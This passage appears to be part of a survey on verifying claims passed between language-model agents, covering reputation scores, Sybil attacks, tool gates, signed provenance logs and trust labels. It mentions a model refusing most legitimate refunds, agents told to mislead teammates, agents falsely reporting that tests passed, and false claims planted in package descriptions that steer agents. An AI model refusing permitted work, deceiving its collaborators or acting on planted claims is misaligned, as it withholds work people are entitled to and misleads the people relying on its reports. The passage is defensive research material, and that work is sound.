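Schuster and colleagues attached invented circulation figures to newspapers and follower counts to social media accounts. Low circulation was 100 to 5,000 copies and high was 25,000 to 600,000, while low follower counts were 1 to 99 and high were 1,000 to 999,999. All 13 models tended to favour the more popular source. To check whether the models were just drawn to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID". The preference disappeared, so the models were responding to what the number meant.

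In the test of credentials described earlier, Khan and colleagues found that models responded consistently to journals' citation indices, but less consistently to a source's age or follower count. For followers, the difference from the first study may come from the size of the gaps between counts, since well-known outlets probably all have large followings. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly which source was better, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between stories.

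Khan and colleagues also had models choose among Amazon sellers, most of whom the models were unlikely to know by name. When not told what to prioritise, GPT-4.1 Nano tended to pick highly rated sellers. Mistral Nemo gave more weight to ratings and positive feedback than other models did, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price. Two agents could therefore draw different conclusions from the same seller's reputation.

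Popularity can still be useful evidence, since a newspaper with 600,000 readers probably hears about its mistakes more often than one with 500. But a high count is informative only if popular sources are right more often on the kind of claim in question, and neither study measured that.

### How ratings become a reputation score

A reputation score is meant to improve on popularity by counting how past dealings turned out. An influential method comes from Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). They designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered requests with fake files. It has four steps:

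1. Each participant takes its satisfactory dealings with every other participant and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. A negative result counts as zero.
2. It divides each result by the total, so that the shares it gives out add up to 100%. Otherwise, a dishonest rater could give its friends ratings as high as it liked.
3. Each participant's new score is the sum of the shares it receives, weighted by the current scores of those giving them.
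4. The software repeats the third step until the scores settle.

In an invented example with three agents, A has had seven good dealings and one bad one with B, a net score of 6. It has had three good dealings and one bad one with C, a net score of 2. A divides its trust in proportion to these scores, so B gets 6/8, or 75%, and C gets 25%. B's experience is similar, so it gives A 75% and C 25%. C gives A and B 50% each.

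| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 39.6% | 20.8% |
| Settled | 40% | 40% | 20% |

In the first round, for instance, A receives 75% of B's 33.3% and 50% of C's, for a total of 41.7%. C's share falls because the others rate it lower, and its own ratings then count for less.

A's 40% is its share of a fixed total, not the probability that its next claim is true. Three excellent agents could therefore have the same scores as three mediocre ones. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method treats an agent nobody has dealt with like one that has performed badly.

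Two assumptions from file sharing also fit refunds poorly. The first is that raters know how a transaction turned out. Someone who downloads a fake file usually finds out on opening it, but B might not learn for weeks that it paid a refund nobody was owed. Until then, it would rate A's request as satisfactory. The second is that participants who provide good files also give honest ratings. An agent could do its own work well and still rate a dishonest partner highly.

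### One party with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that pass for separate participants. John Douceur, who described the attack in 2002, argued that a system can't rule it out under realistic conditions without a central authority to vouch for identities. Each identity can be new and have its own valid key, so the attacker doesn't need to impersonate an existing participant.

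The attack defeats a simple vote, since four false identities outvote three honest agents. It also defeats the basic form of EigenTrust. Suppose C creates a second identity, D, and the two give all their trust to each other. A and B each still give C 25% of their trust but get none back. The combined score of A and B therefore shrinks by a quarter every round, until C and D hold nearly all the trust.

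Kamvar and colleagues address this by naming a few participants in advance as trustworthy and returning a fixed share of the total score to them each round:

new scores = (1 − *a*) × scores from ratings + *a* × starting trust

If the operator trusts only A in advance and sets *a* to 0.2, C and D together settle at 50% instead of 100%. C still gains a lot, because it would have had about 17% without the second identity.

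A short formula shows what limits the attack. Let *q* be the share of trust that each honest agent gives to the attacker's identities. If those identities rate only one another, and none of them is trusted in advance, then:

attacker's total score / honest agents' total score = (1 − *a*) × *q* / *a*

Here that is 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.2, or 1, which gives each side half. The formula doesn't include the number of false identities, so a hundred of them would share the same 50%. An attacker gains more by winning good ratings from honest agents than by adding identities. If *q* were 5%, the attacker's share would fall to 17%. Raising *a* to 0.5 while *q* stays at 25% would reduce the share to 20%, but the scores would then depend more on the operator's initial choice.

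That choice is the method's weak point, because Kamvar and colleagues warn that none of the participants trusted in advance must belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In their simulations, the method greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of participants were colluding. But it wouldn't help B if B ignored the scores and just counted how many agents agreed.

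Charging for identities is another defence. If each costs 10 dollars and an attacker needs ten, the attack costs 100 dollars, less than a single 120-dollar refund. At 20 dollars each, the attacker loses money on the first refund but can reuse the identities on the next order. Honest newcomers also have to pay. Identity checks help only if the issuer confirms that different identities have different owners, because one company can hold a hundred genuine keys.

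### Credibility scores for language-model agents

Recent systems apply similar ideas to teams of language-model agents. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at a default score such as 0.5 and update it after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution is the agent's share of responsibility for that answer, which a separate language model usually estimates from the discussion. For example, with a learning rate of 0.5, an agent's score of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a contribution of 0.4 to a good answer, or falls to 0.4 after the same contribution to a bad one. A coordinator then takes the scores into account when it combines the agents' next answers.

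In the main experiments, three of the five agents were told to mislead the others. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the scores raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5 7B agents from 65% to 75.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains for every model on all four main benchmarks, but their results include a 7-point loss for one Mistral configuration.

On GSM8K, a plain majority vote did better than the scores, even when most agents were dishonest. It could do so because the dishonest agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion. That made them fairly weak opponents, and the gains might not hold against more determined ones.

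The method depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini judged code poorly. On 50 programming problems, teams with credibility scores solved at most 16%, while a single agent solved 32% before any discussion. A stronger judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that it might then be simpler to give the judge the task.

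Raja describes TrustTrade, a 2026 system that gives more weight to agents whose answers are consistent with one another. That could help if honest agents make unrelated mistakes, but it would also give more weight to copies, which agree perfectly. Raja also cites a finding by Prakash that when agents can exaggerate their own quality, assigning work by reported quality can be worse than assigning it at random.

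If agents can rejoin under new names, a starting score of 0.5 also lets an agent whose score has fallen to 0.2 gain by starting again. Kamvar and colleagues made it a design requirement that newcomers get no such advantage, but this means honest newcomers have to earn their first ratings from nothing.

An agent can also keep its name and earn its reputation honestly before misusing it. If A makes fifty justified refund requests of 5 dollars each, its score will rise, and B may then give more weight to A's request for 120 dollars on order 81. The fifty requests are good evidence of how A behaves when little is at stake, but weaker evidence about a larger request, especially if A made them to raise its score.

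## Checking provenance outside the model's text

A tool gate is ordinary code that sits in front of a tool and checks proofs before an action takes effect. Agent A's good record might persuade agent B to request the 120-dollar refund, but the gate on the payment tool can still block it, because its checks don't use A's reputation or the word "trusted".

### What a tool gate stops

Zhu and colleagues compared what models request with what a gate lets through. Their runtime study (48 tasks, 2,688 initial calls) tested four models on 240 cases each in which a false claim came with an invalid proof.

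| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column were guaranteed, because the gate applies the verification rule described earlier and these proofs were invalid under it. Any other result would have meant a software fault. The models' requests are more informative. Without the gate, Llama would have carried out 130 unjustified actions, Nemotron 125 and GPT-5.4 two. The gate made no difference for Claude, but an operator who later replaced Claude with Llama would depend on it heavily.

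This protection fails if a route to the payment tool bypasses the gate, or if enough compromised approvers sign a false claim.

After each of the 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues gave the model a fresh copy of the true state and asked for its next step. The models chose a safe step every time. A model told only that its request had failed might instead try again.

### Which defects a model can see

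B's model reads a description of the proof, while the gate checks the proof itself. For an approval of the refund on order 81, the difference works out like this:

| Defect | Can the model notice it? | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| The approval expired yesterday | Yes, if the text gives the date | Compares the expiry time with the clock |
| It covers order 80 | Yes, if the text gives the order number | Compares the number with the request |
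| Alice signed twice where two people must sign | Yes, if the text lists the signers | Counts each signer once |
| Someone changed the amount after signing | No | Tests the signature against the exact bytes |
| Someone has already used it for a refund | Only if the model knows about that refund | Checks whether the proof has been used |

Even a visible defect may not change what a model does. In the test of ten defects described earlier, only the reuse of an out-of-date proof had a large effect in at least three models. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary whether a defect appeared in the text, so the test can't show how often models overlook a visible one. It's still safer to leave these comparisons to code.

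### Records that the sender can't write

A gate can check Alice's signature on an approval, but A's signature on "the refund tests passed" adds nothing to A's word. Ghosh addresses this with Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), in which something other than the agent records what the agent does. In the refund example, it works as follows:

1. A asks to use a tool. The request goes to a signing service that A can't control, which allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The service adds its decision to a log.
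2. If the decision is Alice's, the service logs both the question it sends her and her answer.
3. A separate program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the service. If A runs the tool itself, the service marks the result as A's own report.
4. A writes its message to B and attaches the log records that support each claim. The service checks that A is using its own identity, then signs the whole message.
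5. B's software checks the signature and the records against keys it already holds. It grades each claim proven, unproven or failed, without contacting A or the service.

To make tampering detectable, the service computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of every record. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single one remains, and signs that. To show that a record belongs to the log, A supplies only the fingerprints B needs to repeat the calculation:

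fingerprints needed = log₂(number of records), rounded up

That is four for the nine records in Ghosh's worked example and 20 for a log of a million records. If A changes one character in a record, B's calculation gives a different final fingerprint and the check fails.

An approval needs three linked records: what A asked to do, the question the service put to Alice, and her answer. An early version of B's software didn't compare the approval with the current request, so it accepted approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. Ghosh then added an option to compare them.

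His demonstration shows how small changes to the message affect the verdict:

| What A sends | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A 120-dollar request with the records of Alice's approval | Accept |
| The same, plus a claim with no records that the tests passed | Accept, but mark as unproven |
| The same request with one record altered | Reject |
| A 500-dollar request citing Alice's approval of up to 200 dollars | Reject |

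### How well the records exposed false claims

Of the 712 messages with false claims in Ghosh's benchmark, PCM rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten cited real events that later events had undone. In five, tests had passed and then failed after a change to the code. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version.

Ghosh set four targets before the first run, and PCM met two. It marked every claim that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages. It missed the targets of accepting no false claims and proving at least 99% of honest claims, of which it proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). In the two honest claims it failed to prove, the agent had reached a web server, as it claimed, but the server had replied "not found" and the executor recorded an error.

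The final results probably make the protocol look somewhat better than it is. An earlier version of the protocol accepted 23 of 687 false claims. Ghosh fixed the causes of 13 of these errors, then tested the protocol again on an enlarged version of the same benchmark, which he had designed himself. New kinds of false claim might expose new gaps.

Comparing PCM with other designs suggests that its results depend on a rule that ties each claim to records written by someone other than the sender. SCITT, a standard for logging signed statements, caught 162 of the false claims in Ghosh's model of it. It can establish that a record is in the log, but has no rule for deciding whether the record supports the claim. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, caught 208, almost all of them about approvals or permissions. Ghosh concludes that adding more signatures wouldn't be enough to catch the false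 claims these designs missed.

### What a proven claim leaves open

B can guard against outdated evidence by refusing anything older than, say, five minutes, or older than the last change to the order. Ghosh has also designed a form of evidence that includes every later record from the same session, so a sender couldn't leave out a later failure, but it isn't in the current version.

The sender chooses which records to attach, so PCM can't prove that something didn't happen. To confirm that nobody has already refunded order 81, B has to query the refund system directly.

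A proven test result means only that a particular command ran and reported success. The command may have run irrelevant tests, so B needs its own list of acceptable tests. PCM also covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a web host, or that an agent wrote a file. It can't prove, for example, that the customer's parcel arrived.

### Keeping the status attached to the claim

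B's model still has to plan using both proven and unproven claims. Ghosh suggests that B's software first check each message, discard any that fail, and mark each remaining claim as either proven or only asserted by the sender. His own A2A gateway doesn't do this yet, since it forwards the proof without checking it.

These marks can get lost later. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network can verify a message's source, but the source may no longer be explicit once the text enters an agent's context or memory. Earlier sections described how models drop caveats when they rewrite text and why adding them back often fails.

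It is safer to store the verification status as structured data that the model can't edit. For the refund, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | Alice approved a 120-dollar refund on order 81 |
| Status | Unproven |
| Checked by | Nobody |
| Evidence | Customer's message, with a link to the original |

Software copies this record at every handoff, and only the checking program can change the status. If a summarising agent rewrites the claim, the new wording starts as unproven, because it may no longer mean the same thing. The payment gate reads the record and ignores the model's description of it. A summary can still mislead B's model, but it can't trigger a payment based on an unproven approval.

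### Trust labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, extends this to everything an agent reads. Each item of data gets a trust label, and software applies two rules:

label of a result = lowest label among its inputs

action allowed if label of the request ≥ minimum for that action

Suppose B's operator uses four levels and requires at least level 2 for a refund:

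| What B reads | Label |
|---|---|
| The customer's e-mail | 0 |
| A's summary of the case | 1 |
| The order record from the company database | 2 |
| The signed record of Alice's approval | 3 |

If B's model reads all four and writes a refund request, the request gets label 0 and the software blocks it, even if the e-mail affected only the tone of the reply. This prevents a hidden instruction in the e-mail from causing a payment, but it also blocks the refund when the e-mail is polite and truthful.

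Labels tend to fall because adding an input can lower the minimum level but never raise it. If one item in ten is below the required level, and the items are independent, a request built from ten items has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being usable, and one built from 20 has a 12% chance. Software also can't tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so it has to count everything the model read. An agent that keeps a long memory may soon be unable to do anything that requires trust.

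One remedy is to label each part of an action separately. B's software could take the amount from the order record and the permission from Alice's approval, which would give the payment a label of 2. The e-mail could then influence only the written reply. Another remedy is to raise a label after a check, such as when Alice confirms the exact refund. But if she confirms without reading, untrusted data gets a high label.

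Source labels don't help much if all the useful information comes from untrusted sources. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied agents choosing between two software packages in a public catalogue, where one publisher's description contained a false claim about the other package. They tested CaMeL, a defence that labels values by source. Its strict policy stopped all 131 attacks that had worked without a defence, but also refused all 348 honest choices. Its permissive policy stopped no attacks and refused nothing.

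The user had asked the agent to find a package, so the name had to come from the catalogue. Every candidate therefore had the same origin, and a rule based on origin could only accept all of them or none. Louck and colleagues wrote the policies themselves because CaMeL has none for this task. Provenance labels work better for refunds, because the company already has trusted records of the order and the approval.

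### Grading everyone in the chain

A source can be graded on how often it has been wrong, whereas a label usually reflects what kind of source it is. Raja takes this approach from the study of hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Scholars kept an *isnad* with each report, a list of everyone who had passed it on, and graded those people for honesty and accuracy. Raja applies the same method to the programs, models and people that handle a claim in an AI system.

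By default, a chain again gets the grade of its lowest-graded member, and a chain with a missing step is graded weak at best. Each member has a separate grade for each subject, and a new version of a model starts ungraded. Unlike a plain label's grade, a chain's grade can rise within the limits described earlier if an independent chain supports the same claim.

The system also checks whether the claim contradicts information it already stores, then combines the two results. It serves a consistent claim from a reliable chain and sends a contradictory one to a person. If any member of the chain has the lowest grade, "rejected", the system quarantines the claim regardless of its content.

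Raja tested this on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, after inserting errors such as swapped digits and missing negations. Among the claims held out for evaluation, the system quarantined 4,057 (29%) because of a rejected member, and it served no corrupted claims. But it served only 4.8% of the claims in the main comparison, and 7% to 10% under other settings. Its content check couldn't judge most textbook prose, so most claims waited for a reviewer. Raja simulated a reviewer who never made mistakes, which may be a large part of why the system served no corrupted claims.

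The grading also missed the worst source, a program that corrupted 18% of its claims. Too few of them came up for checking, so the program never received a grade. The other three programs received sensible grades, including one that corrupted 15% of its claims and was correctly rejected. When Raja increased the number of checks, the share of claims served fell from 10.0% to 5.9%, because the default rule marked down reliable programs too readily.

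An agent that rarely handles refunds could go ungraded in the same way. An operator should therefore track how much evidence supports each grade and treat "ungraded" as a warning.

### Limiting who may assert what

Louck and colleagues ask instead whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim at all, which they call standing:

claim admitted if speaker = subject, or speaker has authority over that kind of claim

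In one example, the description of a package called poolwarden says that development of its rival, connreef, has stopped. The agent installs poolwarden after reading this, even though the catalogue shows that connreef was updated 14 months more recently and has 69 times as many downloads. The software prevents the agent from seeing the sentence by removing it before the agent chooses, because poolwarden's publisher has no standing to make that statement. The software doesn't need to check whether the statement is true.

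An operator could write similar rules for refunds, accepting agent A's descriptions of its own tool calls but accepting claims about what Alice approved only from the approval service, and claims about what the customer paid only from the finance system.

In the package experiments, when software removed only the sentence the rule had flagged, 130 of the 131 attacks failed and none of the 348 honest choices changed. The rule flagged 0.9% of 645 honest pairs of entries. The attacks all contained the kind of claim the rule is designed to flag, so the high success rate is partly a result of the test's design.

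A test in which the attacker knew how the checks worked is more convincing. Of the attacker's 30 templates, 27 passed the checks in every trial. Twenty-nine went on to the next stage, but they changed only 6 of 348 decisions. Wording that passed the checks was usually too vague to persuade the agent.

Louck and colleagues also tested whether it was enough to tell the agent who was speaking:

| Treatment of the false claim | Attacks that worked, out of 72 | Honest choices changed |
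|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher as the speaker | 72 | 6.2% |
| Name the publisher and add a warning | 51 | 9.3% |
| Keep the sentence, with a disclaimer around it | 3 | 2.8% |
| Remove the sentence | 0 | 2.6% |
| Remove the whole description | 0 | 21.0% |

Naming the publisher as the source of the claim had no effect. The agent repeated that the publisher had made the claim, then reasoned as if it were true. Where the disclaimer failed, the agent had mistaken it for an official warning about the honest package. In a separate test, 69 of 72 attacks still worked when the attacker's package had a valid signature, and half of the agent's replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

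This approach can fail because it relies on a language model that can misjudge who a claim in ordinary prose is about. Two such models flagged honest pairs at similar rates but agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either one flagged. Results also vary by agent. Across thirteen more models, the attack worked in 50.7% of decisions without the defence, and 10.3% of those successful attacks still worked when software removed the false sentence.

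The rule also lets speakers lie about themselves. If A falsely reports that its own tests passed, the rule admits the claim because A has standing to make it. Raja's method would eventually lower A's grade if someone caught enough of these false reports. PCM would mark the first one as unproven, because no independent record supports it. For refunds, it seems sensible to use standing for claims about other people and require records for claims about the sender's own work.

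### What enforcement costs

The most obvious drawback is refusing legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule described earlier, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims. Zhu and colleagues call this a possible drawback of the rule, but Llama completed every task with a true claim under the same rule, so the refusals may have more to do with the model or how the test presented the proof.

A rough calculation shows that blocking every request can cost more than it saves. Suppose that B receives 1,000 requests for 120 dollars each, that 50 of them are false, and that each request the software blocks takes up 10 dollars' worth of a person's time. Blocking them all would cost 10,000 dollars and prevent 6,000 dollars of losses, so it would be worthwhile only if more than one request in twelve were false.

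A check that performed as PCM did in Ghosh's benchmark would hold back about 49 of the false requests. It would also hold back about 160 honest ones, because PCM rejected 2 of 83 honest messages and marked 12 as unproven. The check would cost about $2,100 and prevent about $5,900 in losses. The 12 unproven messages had omitted the option that compares the approval with the request, so senders could reduce the cost by including it.

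The computing overhead is small by comparison. A PCM message with one claim is 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, 7 to 13 times the size of the same message without proof. Checking it takes about a millisecond, although the sender may first have to wait about a second for the log to update.

Managing keys is harder. In the current version of PCM, one key signs messages, permissions and the log's fingerprints, so a thief who copied it could forge all three. Independent witnesses can countersign the log, which makes a forged history easier to detect, but they don't countersign messages or permissions. If the key leaks, B has to stop accepting it and treat everything it has accepted since the leak as unverified. Honest senders then have to get their messages signed again.

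B also depends on the recorder being right. PCM classifies an action partly by the tool name in the log. If an executor recorded a web request under the name of the tool that runs tests, PCM could accept a successful request as proof that the tests had passed. Ghosh recommends running the signing service under a different account or on a different machine from the agents. One small service is easier to inspect than many agents, but a mistake in it can affect every claim it records.

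### What the tests don't yet cover

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and what their conclusions rest on. They distinguish what influenced an action from what supported it, which a simple log can confuse. A false note in memory can cause B to pay a refund, but it isn't evidence that the refund is owed. A complete log would show that B read the note, but an auditor would still need to check whether the note justified the payment.

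The survey identifies three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses of it, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions.
- No benchmark in its catalogue tests the complete provenance chain.
- Few works report records that reveal tampering or carry an independent party's attestation.

These findings apply only to the works the survey covers. Wang and colleagues followed citations from 15 chosen works, and nobody outside the team checked their classifications. They also advise more caution about their conclusions on monitoring and on blocking actions at run time, because more of the work in those areas hasn't been peer reviewed.

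PCM helps to fill the third gap, since its log makes tampering detectable. Its benchmark doesn't fill the second, because it tests whether a receiver accepts a message and its proof, not what happens when agents summarise the claim, store it and act on it a week later. Zhu and colleagues tried to run a test across all stages, but it gave no usable results.

Testing each stage separately can't easily replace testing them all together, because errors at one stage can cause errors at the next. A summary that drops "not checked" might lead an approver to sign a false claim, and the payment gate would then accept a valid proof. If four stages each handled 95% of claims correctly, about 81% of claims would get through all four without an error, but that figure assumes the stages' errors are independent.
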